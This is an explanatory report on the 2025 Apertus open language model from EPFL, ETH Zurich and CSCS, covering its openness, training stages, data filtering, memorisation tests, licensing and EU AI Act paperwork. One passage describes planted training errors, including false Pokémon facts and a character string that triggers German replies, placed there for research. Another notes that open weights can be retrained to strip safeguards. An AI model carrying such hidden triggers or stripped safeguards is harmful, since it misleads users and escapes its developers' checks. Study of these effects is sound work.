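# The September 2025 release of the Apertus language model

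## Who built Apertus and how the launch was announced

Apertus is a pair of large language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, released on 2 September 2025. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed the models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The developers chose the name, Latin for "open", because they published the source code, training recipes and documentation of the training data along with the models, which few makers of language models do.

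### Language models and degrees of openness

A language model is a program that calculates how a text is likely to continue. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), gives the example of "The early bird", for which the most probable continuation is "catches the worm". The model turns the words into numbers and uses many rounds of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a longer answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and calculates again.

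The result of the arithmetic depends on the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. During training, a computer runs the model over enormous amounts of text, the training data, and compares its predictions with the words that actually follow. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. The final values are the model's weights. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone with these files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The files do not show which texts the developer used or how it filtered them.

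Training on text alone produces a base model, which can only continue what a user types. Developers usually train it further on sample requests and answers to produce an instruct model, which can follow instructions and hold a conversation. Apertus came in both forms at both sizes. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a finished product that combines an instruct model with servers, a web page or app, and often extras such as web search.

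Developers differ in how much of this they release. OpenAI's GPT-5 is closed, so people can use it through the company's servers but can't download its weights. Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them. *Instella* (2025), a paper on a small fully open model, counts Qwen among the families that have widened access to strong models, but notes that most open-weight models come without their training datasets, pipelines or detailed settings. Its examples of full openness include OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which was released with its data recipes, preprocessing scripts and training code.

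With the weights alone, an outsider can run a model, adapt it and keep it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer cannot undo such a release, and that malicious users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. With the data and code as well, an outsider can also check whether a particular website was in the training data, or repeat part of the training with one thing changed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the developers' technical report on a later version, acknowledges that fully open models still perform worse than those that release only their weights.

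People still dispute what "open" should mean for AI models such as Apertus. The G7 digital ministers approved a common vocabulary only on 29 May 2026, almost nine months after the Apertus launch, with help from the Open Source Initiative (2026), which maintains the definition of open-source software. Their top label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", is for AI whose weights, code and full training data are all free under an open-source licence. Under the next label down, a developer may describe data that it cannot legally or technically share instead of publishing it. Which of the two labels fits Apertus depends on whether others can obtain all of its training text.

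### The institutions, the people and the money

Apertus came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that EPFL and ETH Zurich started in December 2023. They presented the programme to the public in March 2024, in EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), which already contained the main themes of the Apertus launch. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that science should lead in this field instead of leaving it to a few multinational corporations. He said Switzerland's "digital sovereignty" depended on this, meaning roughly its ability to build and run important technology without relying on foreign companies. Jan Hesthaven, EPFL's provost, argued for openness, saying that "everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained".

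CSCS, which belongs to ETH Zurich, supplied its Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Alps went into service in early 2024 with more than 10,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which are built for AI work. In the same year the two universities founded the Swiss National AI Institute, which now runs the Swiss AI Initiative. According to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme can draw on more than 800 researchers, including 70 professors, at over ten academic institutions. Most of them did not work on Apertus; SATW says more than 100 people created it.

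Three researchers led the project. Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at the ETH AI Center, was the technical lead. Antoine Bosselut heads EPFL's natural language processing laboratory and co-leads the Swiss AI Initiative. Martin Jaggi is professor of machine learning at EPFL and sits on the initiative's steering committee.

Computing time was the largest contribution that the institutions quantified. In March 2024 they set aside ten million GPU hours on Alps for the coming year. A GPU hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training, so a single chip would have needed over 1,100 years to do that much work. The allocation covered Apertus as well as specialised models for fields such as medicine, robotics and climate science. The developers estimate that the main training run of the 70B model used around six million GPU hours, excluding failures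 and downtime. SATW says that this phase occupied more than 4,000 chips for several months, and that the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs.

The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities and four federal research institutes of the ETH Domain, is funding the initiative from 2025 to 2028. The EPFL AI Center puts the ETH Domain's support at 20 million francs. This figure, too, covers the whole programme rather than Apertus alone.

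Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications provider, was the main commercial backer. Its chief technology officer had welcomed the initiative in March 2024, and in May 2025 Swisscom (2025) announced that it had joined the Swiss National AI Institute as a strategic partner. The company wanted closer ties to research on large AI models and could offer the results to customers on its own Swiss AI platform. The September press release acknowledged Swisscom's contribution without giving an amount.

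### The preview in Geneva

The public first heard details in July 2025. The AI centres of EPFL and ETH Zurich hosted the International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit in Geneva, attended by about 50 organisations that work on open language models and trustworthy AI. The Swiss team previewed the model there, while it was in final testing and had no public name. On 9 July, Meyer and Anchisi (2025) set out the plans in *A language model built for the public good* on behalf of the two universities' communications offices.

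| Announced in July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Release in late summer | Released on 2 September |
| Two sizes, 8B and 70B | Both released, each as a base and an instruct model |
| Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | Both sizes released under Apache 2.0 |
| Training on over 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of the text not in English | 15 trillion tokens and 40% in the September announcement |
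| Public code and weights, transparent training data | Code, weights and data documentation online within days |
| Documentation of architecture, training and use | Model descriptions at launch, preprint of the technical report later in September |

An outside check supports the last two rows. The OSAI Index, a Dutch-funded project that grades AI models on openness, listed Apertus in the first half of September. Its editors found the data sources documented, the weights available at many stages of training, and the code published and well described. They linked to an online repository for the technical report but noted that no preprint existed yet. The peer-reviewed version, *Apertus* by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, appeared in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

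The promise about languages is harder to assess. The July article credited the model with "capability in over 1000 languages". An editor's note under the copy on EPFL's site, EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*, records that the English version originally said "fluency". That was a stronger claim, because it meant that a speaker of any of those languages could expect good conversation. According to the note, the developers deliberately trained the model on data from over 1,000 languages, and the model is stronger in many of the languages that other AI systems serve badly.

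The reported number of training languages also changed. The July article gave it as over 1,500, the September press release as more than 1,000, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues as about 1,800. These figures are compatible because the first two are minimums, and they show that the developers delivered the breadth of training data they had promised. The non-English share was 40 per cent of 15 trillion tokens, or 6 trillion, and a few widely written languages probably account for most of that. The counts describe only the training data, so tests in a given small language are needed to show how well the model works in it.

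A July forecast also placed the 70B model among the most powerful fully open models in the world. This was a modest bar because few fully open models of that size existed, and the forecast did not cover closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

### The press release of 2 September

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS sent journalists the announcement under an embargo that ended at 10:00 on 2 September. Their joint text, *Apertus* (2025), listed press contacts at all three institutions and at Swisscom. Swisscom published a slightly different version on its own site. It named the license as Apache 2.0, where the joint text said only "permissive open-source license", and described Swisscom as "a deployment partner" rather than "the strategic partner".

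Jaggi made the most ambitious claim, saying the release was meant as a "blueprint" for developing trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive AI. To build from it, others would need sufficiently complete published files and the necessary hardware. Repeating the 70B training run would take thousands of advanced chips for about three months.

Joshua Tan, who was not part of the development team, called Apertus the best proof so far that AI can be "a form of public infrastructure like highways, water, or electricity". He leads work on the Public AI Inference Utility, a service that undertook to make the model available to people outside Switzerland. His project exists because of this idea, so he had an interest in it. Infrastructure also needs upkeep, and the institutions that built Apertus committed to regular updates. In July 2026 they released Apertus 1.5, which EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* describes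 as building on feedback from the first version and adding the ability to understand images and audio.

Elsewhere, the announcement was worded more carefully than some later accounts. Schlag placed Apertus "among the few fully open LLMs at this scale" and called it a first only for combining multilingualism, transparency and legal compliance as design principles. Some months later, SATW called it the world's first fully open large language model, which is wrong because the fully open OLMo came out in 2024. The institutions said they developed the model "with due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. SATW went further, saying that Apertus was fully compatible with the Act and that no other large model had achieved this. The boldest claim about performance was Bosselut's statement that Apertus shows generative AI "can be both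 powerful and open", and the press release contained no test scores to support it.

The later dispute over Apertus was about what kind of thing the institutions had announced. A close reader of the announcement had little reason to expect a Swiss ChatGPT. The institutions presented the model as a building block for developers and organisations to use in "future applications such as chatbots, translation systems, or educational tools". They intended it for AI researchers, professionals and "experienced enthusiasts", and warned that practical use would require additional components, such as servers, cloud infrastructure or user interfaces. Schulthess, the director of CSCS, said that Apertus was "not a conventional case of technology transfer from research to product".

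Yet members of the public could talk to Apertus from the first day. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), published on 2 September, invited readers to chat with the model at once and described it as available to everyone. Two of the four released models were instruct models, which are designed for conversation, so it was natural for visitors to judge Apertus by the quality of its answers. SATW later objected that the obvious comparison with ChatGPT misses the point, because Apertus is "a kind of engine" for other applications. When version 1.5 came out, Schlag likewise said that Apertus was not about competing with the leading private models. Both statements came after critics had tested the first version, so the September text, which already distinguished a component from a finished product, is better evidence of what the developers intended.

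## What was published and what can be rebuilt from it

Besides the four models, the September release included most of what the developers had used to make them. The technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), lists the parts. Most are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, or GitHub, a website for sharing code.

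| Item | Contents | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two base models | Final weights after training on text | Adapt them to a new task or language |
| Two instruct models | Weights after further training on requests and answers | Run an assistant or chatbot |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Earlier weights, on separate branches (parallel versions) of the model's online folder | Find out when an ability appeared, or resume training from an earlier point |
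| Pretraining code | A modified copy of Nvidia's Megatron-LM training software, with launch scripts | Train another model by the same method |
| Data scripts | Programs that filter and mix the source datasets | Rebuild the training text |
| Post-training code and data | The final set of sample conversations and the programs that use it | Repeat or change the step from base to instruct model |
| Evaluation code | The tests and their settings | Check the developers' scores |
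| Training logs | Error curves for the whole run | Compare a new run with the original |
| Technical report | Design choices, trials and failures | Learn why the developers did what they did |

In slides published by CSCS (2026), a project lead presented the technical report as a 119-page guide to training a language model. The report is useful partly because the developers wrote down what went wrong. For example, at 8 trillion tokens they switched the 8B run to a faster but less precise number format. About 300 billion tokens later, the model's prediction errors jumped, and they switched back to the original format.

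The Apertus developers used another team's open release in this way. They trained their own design on the same text, in the same order, as the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2's training. The small version (1B) reached OLMo 2's error level with 46 per cent fewer tokens, and the 7B version did so with 30 per cent fewer.

Many uses of Apertus need far less than a supercomputer. According to the *apertus finetuning recipes* repository, one GPU with 40 GB of memory is enough to adapt the 8B model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adapting the 70B model requires several GPUs.

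Researchers can also study errors that the developers planted in the training text. These include false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact, and conversations in which an odd string of characters prompts a reply in German. Because the planted texts are public, anyone can test whether their effects survived the later training.

### Architecture and training stages

Both sizes are dense transformers. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the representation of every token using information from the tokens before it. "Dense" means the model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas some other designs use only a fraction for each. The 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. The 70B training run started on 2,048 GPUs and later used 4,096.

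For most of the training, the context (the amount of text the model can consider at once) was 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. The developers then doubled it four times, to 65,536 tokens, by training the model on about 225 billion more tokens, with a larger share of long documents.

They changed the mix of text as the main run went on, moving from broad coverage to smaller and better collections. The 70B model went through five stages:

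| Stage | Trillions of tokens | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 | Educational English web pages, pages in other languages, some code and mathematics |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | Stricter selection of the English pages |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | More mathematics |
| 4 | 12 to 13.5 | A better English collection, and only the top tenth of pages in 20 widely used other languages |
| 5 | 13.5 to 15 | Highly rated code, Wikipedia, translated texts and sample tasks added |

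The 8B run skipped stage 2, using the first data mix until 7 trillion tokens and then the third. The two models therefore differ in training data as well as size, so a researcher can't attribute every difference between them to size.

The developers had planned to stop at 9 trillion tokens. They could extend the run without starting again because they held the learning rate, which determines how far each correction moves the weights, steady until stage 5 and only then lowered it. Many developers instead lower it on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. An outsider can also extend the training from a checkpoint before stage 5 without starting again.

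### From base model to instruct model

Post-training had two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the base models on roughly four million sample requests with suitable answers. About 46,000 of these were in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Post-Training Data Processing Pipeline* contains the programs that prepared the samples, including one that removes material with restrictive licences. In a trial with the 8B model, this filter lowered the average test score from 0.466 to 0.435, according to the peer-reviewed version of the technical report.

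The second step used Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). For each request, the fine-tuned model wrote ten reference answers, and another model scored them. Any further answer's reward was the share of those ten whose scores it equaled or beat, so eight out of ten gave a reward of 0.8. Training made highly ranked answers more likely and penalized drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

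For about 380,000 uncontroversial requests, an existing model of what people prefer scored the answers. For about 73,000 controversial ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded each answer from 1 to 9 on how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter. The developers wrote the charter's eleven articles for this purpose, drawing on Swiss values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. One article requires that people always keep ultimate control over decisions.

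The developers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents. On average, 97.3 per cent of those who took a side agreed that chatbots should follow a given article. But few people would oppose articles on preventing harm or communicating respectfully. The developers did not ask respondents whether they liked Apertus's answers on divisive questions.

Outsiders can rerun the QRPO training but can't fully audit it. Qwen and Meta's Llama models generated many of the answers it used, and Qwen also graded answers against the Charter. Both families have open weights but unpublished training data, so nobody outside the companies can trace a bias in their answers back to that data. Apertus may have picked up such biases.

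### How the developers filtered the training text

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS announced that the training data was "openly accessible". In practice, they published scripts that rebuild it from public collections. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, through two cleaned collections, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages).

The most unusual filter deals with websites that don't want AI companies to use their pages. A site can state this in its robots.txt file, but developers who respect the file at all usually apply it only from the day of the crawl onwards. The Apertus team applied it to the past as well:

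1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. They looked for a block on at least one of the main AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot.
4. Where they found one, they deleted the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

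If a site had no robots.txt file or was offline, the developers treated its text as available. The robots.txt filter removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the tokens in other languages.

Suppose a regional newspaper went online in 2015 and blocked only GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, in the spring of 2024. The Apertus filter removes all of its articles, including those from the nine years before the block. A filter that applied only the rules in force on the day of each crawl would keep those earlier articles. The Apertus filter would also keep them if the newspaper were too small for the top million domains, had closed before January 2025, or had not added the block until February 2025. Copies on other websites stay in, because the filter checks only the domain.

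One set of figures in the technical report is inconsistent. An appendix reports that about 2.2 million English documents were removed because of crawler blocks. They total 6.7 billion characters, or perhaps 2 billion tokens, but 8 per cent of the English collection is about 400 billion tokens. The report doesn't explain the gap. Outsiders can investigate it using the saved robots.txt files, the lists of blocked domains and the datasets that mark which documents passed, all of which the OSAI Index links to. Website owners can also look up their own domains in the lists.

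The filter for personal data is much simpler. It searches for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers), and replaces them with neutral markers. It does not search for names, phone numbers, home addresses or medical details. The developers did not use it on code or mathematics, where too many harmless strings look like personal data.

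To filter toxic content, the developers trained a classifier in each of nine languages, including English, German, French and Italian, and removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest scores. A fixed percentage is a crude rule because it removes harmless pages if a language has few toxic ones and leaves toxic pages in if it has many. The filter also skipped the other 1,800 or so languages and some large English collections, including the educational pages of stage 1, which the developers considered clean enough. The Swiss AI Initiative shares the classifiers on its Hugging Face page, so others can check their scores.

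### Goldfish loss and memorisation

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. To reduce this, the Apertus developers changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible. Their version, the Goldfish loss, leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

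Here *L* is the number of tokens in the passage, and *P* is the probability that a model with parameters *θ* assigns to token *x<sub>i</sub>*, given the tokens before it. *G<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it is masked, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. In ordinary training, every *G<sub>i</sub>* is 1.

Apertus training masked 2 per cent of tokens, or 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. The model still uses a masked token as context for predicting later ones, but it is not trained to predict the masked token itself. To reproduce a 500-token passage, it would have to predict about ten masked tokens correctly.

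This works only if every copy of a passage has the same gaps, because otherwise the model could learn a missing token from another copy. The program therefore calculates from the preceding 50 tokens whether to mask the next one. (At one point the authors describe the mask as random for each batch, but their published algorithm uses this fixed rule.)

To test the method, the developers added excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of copyright-free books, to the training text. Some appeared once and others up to 128 times. Afterwards they gave the models the opening of an excerpt, between 50 and 5,000 tokens long, and compared the next 500 tokens the models produced with the original. They scored the match with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated Gutenberg texts score about 0.18.

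When given openings of 500 tokens, the 70B model scored 0.178 on excerpts absent from its training text and 0.188 on excerpts repeated 128 times in it. The longest unbroken match grew from about five tokens to six or seven.

Repetition could also have produced these low scores. When the model always picked the most probable next token, it tended to repeat itself, and repetitive text can't match a book. The developers therefore reran the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The text became about as varied as the originals, but the scores stayed low.

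Their evidence that masking was responsible comes from smaller models, which they trained with and without it. Masking kept recitation low at every size, although recitation rose slightly in the largest of these models (8B) when a text had appeared many times.

The method failed for some texts. Of 10,672 excerpts, 22 had scores of 0.7 or more, which means the model reproduced most of the passage. All 22 came from widely copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Web pages often break the lines of these texts in different places, and one extra line break changes the calculation that decides which tokens to mask. The model can then learn from one copy what was masked in another.

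The protection is therefore weakest for the texts that people copy most, probably including popular song lyrics. The project lead's slides from CSCS nevertheless list "no memorisation" as a property of Apertus. The tests support a weaker claim, that the model rarely recites long passages word for word. They don't show whether it can repeat private facts in different words.

### The language counts

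The technical report's count of 1,811 languages in the pretraining text comes from software that identifies each document's language, as the developers explain in the peer-reviewed version. The post-training data covers 149 languages, and the tests cover 94.

The amount of text in FineWeb-2 varies greatly by language. Russian, Chinese, German, Spanish, Japanese and French make up 60 per cent of the documents, and the 40 largest languages make up almost 98 per cent. More than 1,700 other languages make up the remaining 2.4 per cent.

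EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS advertise "1811 natively supported languages" in the model's Hugging Face description. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, because for most of these languages the developers have no test of whether Apertus can write a correct sentence.

### Can others repeat the training run?

The training method is public, but EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS overstated what can be rebuilt when they promised "full reproducibility of the training process" in their press release.

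Other organisations host most of the source collections. The developers recorded which versions they used, but the scripts can't rebuild the text if a host withdraws a collection. The developers ask people who want personal or copyrighted material removed to contact them or the owners of the datasets. Each deletion by an owner makes the rebuilt text slightly different from the original.

A second training run would not produce identical weights, because small differences in hardware and software add up over a million training steps. The 70B run also had to go back to an earlier checkpoint once, probably because of a hardware fault. A realistic aim is a model that behaves much like Apertus.

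Most universities can't do even that, because they don't have thousands of chips to spare for three months. The developers estimate that the chips alone would use around 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) partially checked the data in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. They built a search index of 8.6 trillion tokens from the Apertus collections, about twice as many as the largest earlier index of this kind. Researchers can use it to look for slurs or the names of chemical weapons in the model's training text. The index shows that a team can assemble and search the data on a very large scale. But this team had contributed to Apertus and worked on the Alps supercomputer, so they had help that outsiders would lack, and they did not train a new model.

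It is unclear whether anyone has tried to repeat the full training run. Even a smaller test would be informative. An outside group could rebuild the training text for one stage, continue training from a published checkpoint for a few billion tokens, and compare its error curve with the one in the public logs.

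## The licence, the terms of use and where to get the models

Most users want to run or adapt the finished Apertus models, and few will ever retrain them. Running or adapting them requires permission, the files and a suitable computer. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS gave permission through Apache 2.0, a software licence that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004.

### What Apache 2.0 allows

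Anyone may use, change, sell and pass on work licensed under Apache 2.0 without paying or publishing their own changes. The licence also covers any contributors' patents that the work depends on, but a user who sues over patents in the work loses that protection. Anyone who passes on copies must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The developers give no warranty, so a user generally can't claim damages from them if the model gives bad advice.

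A law firm in Zurich could therefore train the 8B model on its own contracts and sell the result as a closed product. It would have to include the licence and the notices, but it could keep the contracts and its training method secret.

Swisscom said in its launch announcement that Apache 2.0 covered everything the team had published, including the documentation and source code. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were more careful, referring to "permissive-use licenses" in the plural. Their collection of Romansh texts, for example, is under CC BY 4.0, which requires users to credit the source.

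The large web collections are licensed by their publishers, but those licences cover the collections, and the copyright in each page stays with its owner. A newspaper article that passed the robots.txt filter, for example, still belongs to the newspaper. Because the training text isn't all under open-source licences, the second-highest label in the G7 vocabulary probably fits Apertus better than the top one.

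### The acceptable use policy

At launch, users had to fill in a form on Hugging Face before they could download the models. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS asked for each user's name, country and affiliation, and recorded their location from their IP address. Users then had to accept an "Acceptable Use Policy" dated 1 September 2025, which dealt with legal claims and personal data and, despite its title, did not list forbidden uses.

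Users agreed to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the two universities against claims by third parties. If a company built a chatbot on Apertus, the chatbot invented a criminal record for a real person, and that person sued ETH Zurich, the company would have to pay for the university's defence and any damages. Winkler's *Apertus tested*, a review for the German technology site heise, described the clause as a promise not to hold the institutions liable. Apache 2.0 already provides roughly that, but the policy also made users cover other people's claims. Apache 2.0 has an indemnity too, but it applies only to distributors who choose to offer customers their own warranty.

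The policy also made each user an "independent controller" of any personal data in the model or its answers. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how personal data is processed and is answerable for it. A company that ran a chatbot on Apertus therefore couldn't simply refer a complaint about personal data to the universities.

In return, the universities promised to help users remove personal data from the model's answers by regularly publishing a file of hash values based on the deletion requests they had received. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but recovering the text from the code is hard, so the universities could circulate the list without openly publishing the data that people wanted deleted. A user's software could calculate hashes for the phrases in each answer and remove any phrase whose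 hash was on the list.

A filter of this kind catches only exact matches, because changing one letter changes the hash. A list containing "Anna Muster" would not catch "A. Muster" unless the universities had added that form as well. Using the filter was also optional, since the policy only "strongly" advised users to download a new file every six months.

### Whether the gate was compatible with open source

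The press release mentioned terms and conditions on Hugging Face but didn't describe them, and the combination of licence and policy confused some readers. It's FOSS's *Switzerland Launches Apertus*, an article on a Linux news site, mistook the policy for a "custom open source license".

A participant on the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out that the policy bound only the person who accepted it. If that person passed on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, the next user had to follow only Apache 2.0. This matters because the Initiative's criteria for open-source licences require that everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without having to accept a further licence. Another argument on the forum was that a duty to obey data protection law is redundant, because the law applies anyway.

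The indemnity is harder to defend. It is a new obligation with no upper limit, and a forum participant said it might be an additional restriction. Some organisations can't accept such terms. US federal agencies, for example, generally may not promise to cover unlimited future costs.

Other users objected to the form. One uploaded a copy of the 8B base model, *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, and advertised it as the same model "without privacy-violating gating mechanism". Apache 2.0 allows such copies, so people could get the model without filling in the form, and the gate mainly burdened those who used the official page.

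Apertus therefore had an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, from the start, and it was fair to call the model open source. But at launch the official download came with a condition that the licence doesn't contain, so a company's lawyers had to read more than the licence.

### What became of the gate and the filter

The developers later removed the gate from the first version. It was gone from the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509* page by 9 June 2026 and from the 70B base model's page by July. It is unclear exactly when or why they removed it.

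The filter had not appeared on those pages by July 2026, ten months after launch. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS had originally written in the model description, "Currently no output filter is provided", and asked users to check back regularly. They left that sentence in place and gave no reason. They may have received no deletion requests that called for a filter, but a user who followed the advice to update every six months would have found no filter to download.

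With version 1.5, the developers again set conditions for access to the model and dropped the earlier filter. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page requires an email address, a username and agreement to a new acceptable use policy. To handle deletion requests, the developers now promise to update the filters on their training data and to try to release new weights at least twice a year.

New weights could help where a hash filter fails, such as when the model outputs a private fact in different words. But the developers made version 1.5 by continuing to train the first version, so removing a person's details from the new training text doesn't erase what the old weights contain, although further training may weaken it. Copies of the old weights also still circulate.

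### The documents for the EU AI Act

Switzerland is outside the EU, but the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its duties for such providers took effect on 2 August 2025, a month before the launch. Providers must publish a summary of their training content using a mandatory template from the EU's AI Office, according to *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork, but they still have to publish this summary.

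The Apertus developers completed theirs on 1 September 2025 and linked it from the model's page, along with documents for the EU's code of practice. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. It includes a form for describing a model's technical properties, training, energy consumption and intended use.

In a March 2026 evaluation, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the public summary 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness, the highest marks of any summary it assessed in its initial research. The developers had filled in every field and marked the sections that didn't apply.

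The lab's most serious criticism was that the summary described the data too vaguely, as public text "derived mainly from web documents". The lab wanted categories such as educational pages, code and mathematics. It also asked the developers to name the EU languages covered, so that writers could tell whether the training text might include their work. Smaller faults included a wrongly formatted date and a missing link to earlier versions.

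A high score means that the developers filled in the form well. The lab did not try to establish whether the developers had the right to use every text.

AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) rates version 1.5 much lower, at 54.2 per cent for transparency and 61.0 per cent for usefulness. Almost all of the drop came from one section, which scored close to zero because the developers declared that they had used web crawlers this time but gave no details about them.

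### Training compute and the EU threshold

The AI Act has stricter rules for models that could pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. It presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb puts the operations at six for each parameter and token. Two are for calculating the prediction, and four are for working out how to correct the parameters. For the 70B model this gives:

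$$C \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the network and got a total of 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 7 per cent more than the rule of thumb gives. The rule leaves out some operations, such as those that compare each token with earlier ones.

By either figure, training the 70B model used about two thirds of the threshold amount of compute. The later training on long documents added a few per cent. At the same compute per token, the developers could have trained the 70B model on about 22 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. The 8B model used less than a tenth of the threshold amount. Apertus therefore does not automatically fall under the stricter rules, although the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

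### From "compliant" to "responsible"

The press release said only that the institutions had developed Apertus "with due consideration" to the law. But on Hugging Face, they listed "Compliant" among the model's key features and described its training data as "fully compliant". The technical report did not go that far, saying that the filtering choices were "designed to" produce models that comply with the AI Act's data provisions.

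Others soon dropped the qualification. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, described the openness of Apertus as "ensuring compliance" with Swiss data protection law and the Act's transparency requirements. Openness can't ensure compliance, because a developer can document its data perfectly and still process personal information unlawfully.

In June 2026 the project's website had a section headed "Compliant at Scale". There, on a page titled *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the Swiss AI Initiative described the model as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the heading had changed to "Responsible at Scale" and the sentence about the Act was gone. The Initiative's new page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, refers to "innovative techniques" for respecting opt-outs, removing personal data and preventing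 memorisation.

The description of version 1.5 changed in the same way. "Compliant" became "Responsible Development", and the developers now say they respect opt-outs "where possible". They have not explained the change, but the new wording fits the evidence better, because the robots.txt filter checked only the largest websites and the 70B model could still recite some famous texts.

Under the terms of the EU's code of practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, even full adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

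### How the openness indexes rated Apertus

The OSAI Index checks 14 items, from training data to software packages. Its entry for Apertus in September 2025 was largely favourable, though the editors noted that there was no version yet for Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. They also asked whether open-source licences covered the whole project, "including all data sources". For this item they linked to the Apache 2.0 file of the 70B instruct model, which isn't enough to establish that.

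In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed Apertus second, after YuLan-Mini, a small Chinese model, and ahead of OLMo. The list appears to run from most to least open. The index's editors had earlier praised Apertus for "genuine openness and data access" in a comment on the French company Mistral.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a second index in December 2025. It awards points for access to a model's weights, data and methods, and for the licences on them. OLMo led at launch with 89 out of 100 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano had 67, but the announcement did not include a score for Apertus. The company noted that legal requirements may force developers to limit access or use, which could apply to a gate like the one on Apertus.

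### Where people could get the models

At launch there were four ways to use Apertus:

| Channel | Who could use it | What it demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | An account, contact details, acceptance of the policy, and suitable hardware |
| Swisscom's Swiss AI Platform | Swisscom's business customers | A business account with Swisscom |
| Public AI Inference Utility | Anyone, but mainly people outside Switzerland | A web browser |
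| Swiss {ai} Weeks | Hackathon participants | A place at an event |

Hugging Face was the only one of the four that gave users the weights themselves. Downloads had passed four million by September 2026, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Swisscom ran the model on its own platform for companies that wanted a Swiss provider and did not want to run their own servers. It supplied a separate interface for the hackathons in Swiss {ai} Weeks, a programme that the two universities' AI centres, Swisscom and several other organisations had started. The developers wanted participants to try the model and suggest improvements for later versions.

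The easiest way for the general public to use Apertus was the Public AI Inference Utility, which the nonprofit Public AI launched on the same day as the model. Public AI had no supercomputer of its own and relied on donated or partner capacity from organisations including Amazon Web Services, the Swiss cloud company Exoscale, AI Singapore and CSCS. For September 2025, it set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries. That equals about 160 GPUs running continuously for the month, or about 2 per cent of the GPU hours in the 70B model's main training run.

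On 16 September Public AI also became an official provider on Hugging Face. Developers could then send requests to Apertus from their own programs without renting or buying a GPU.

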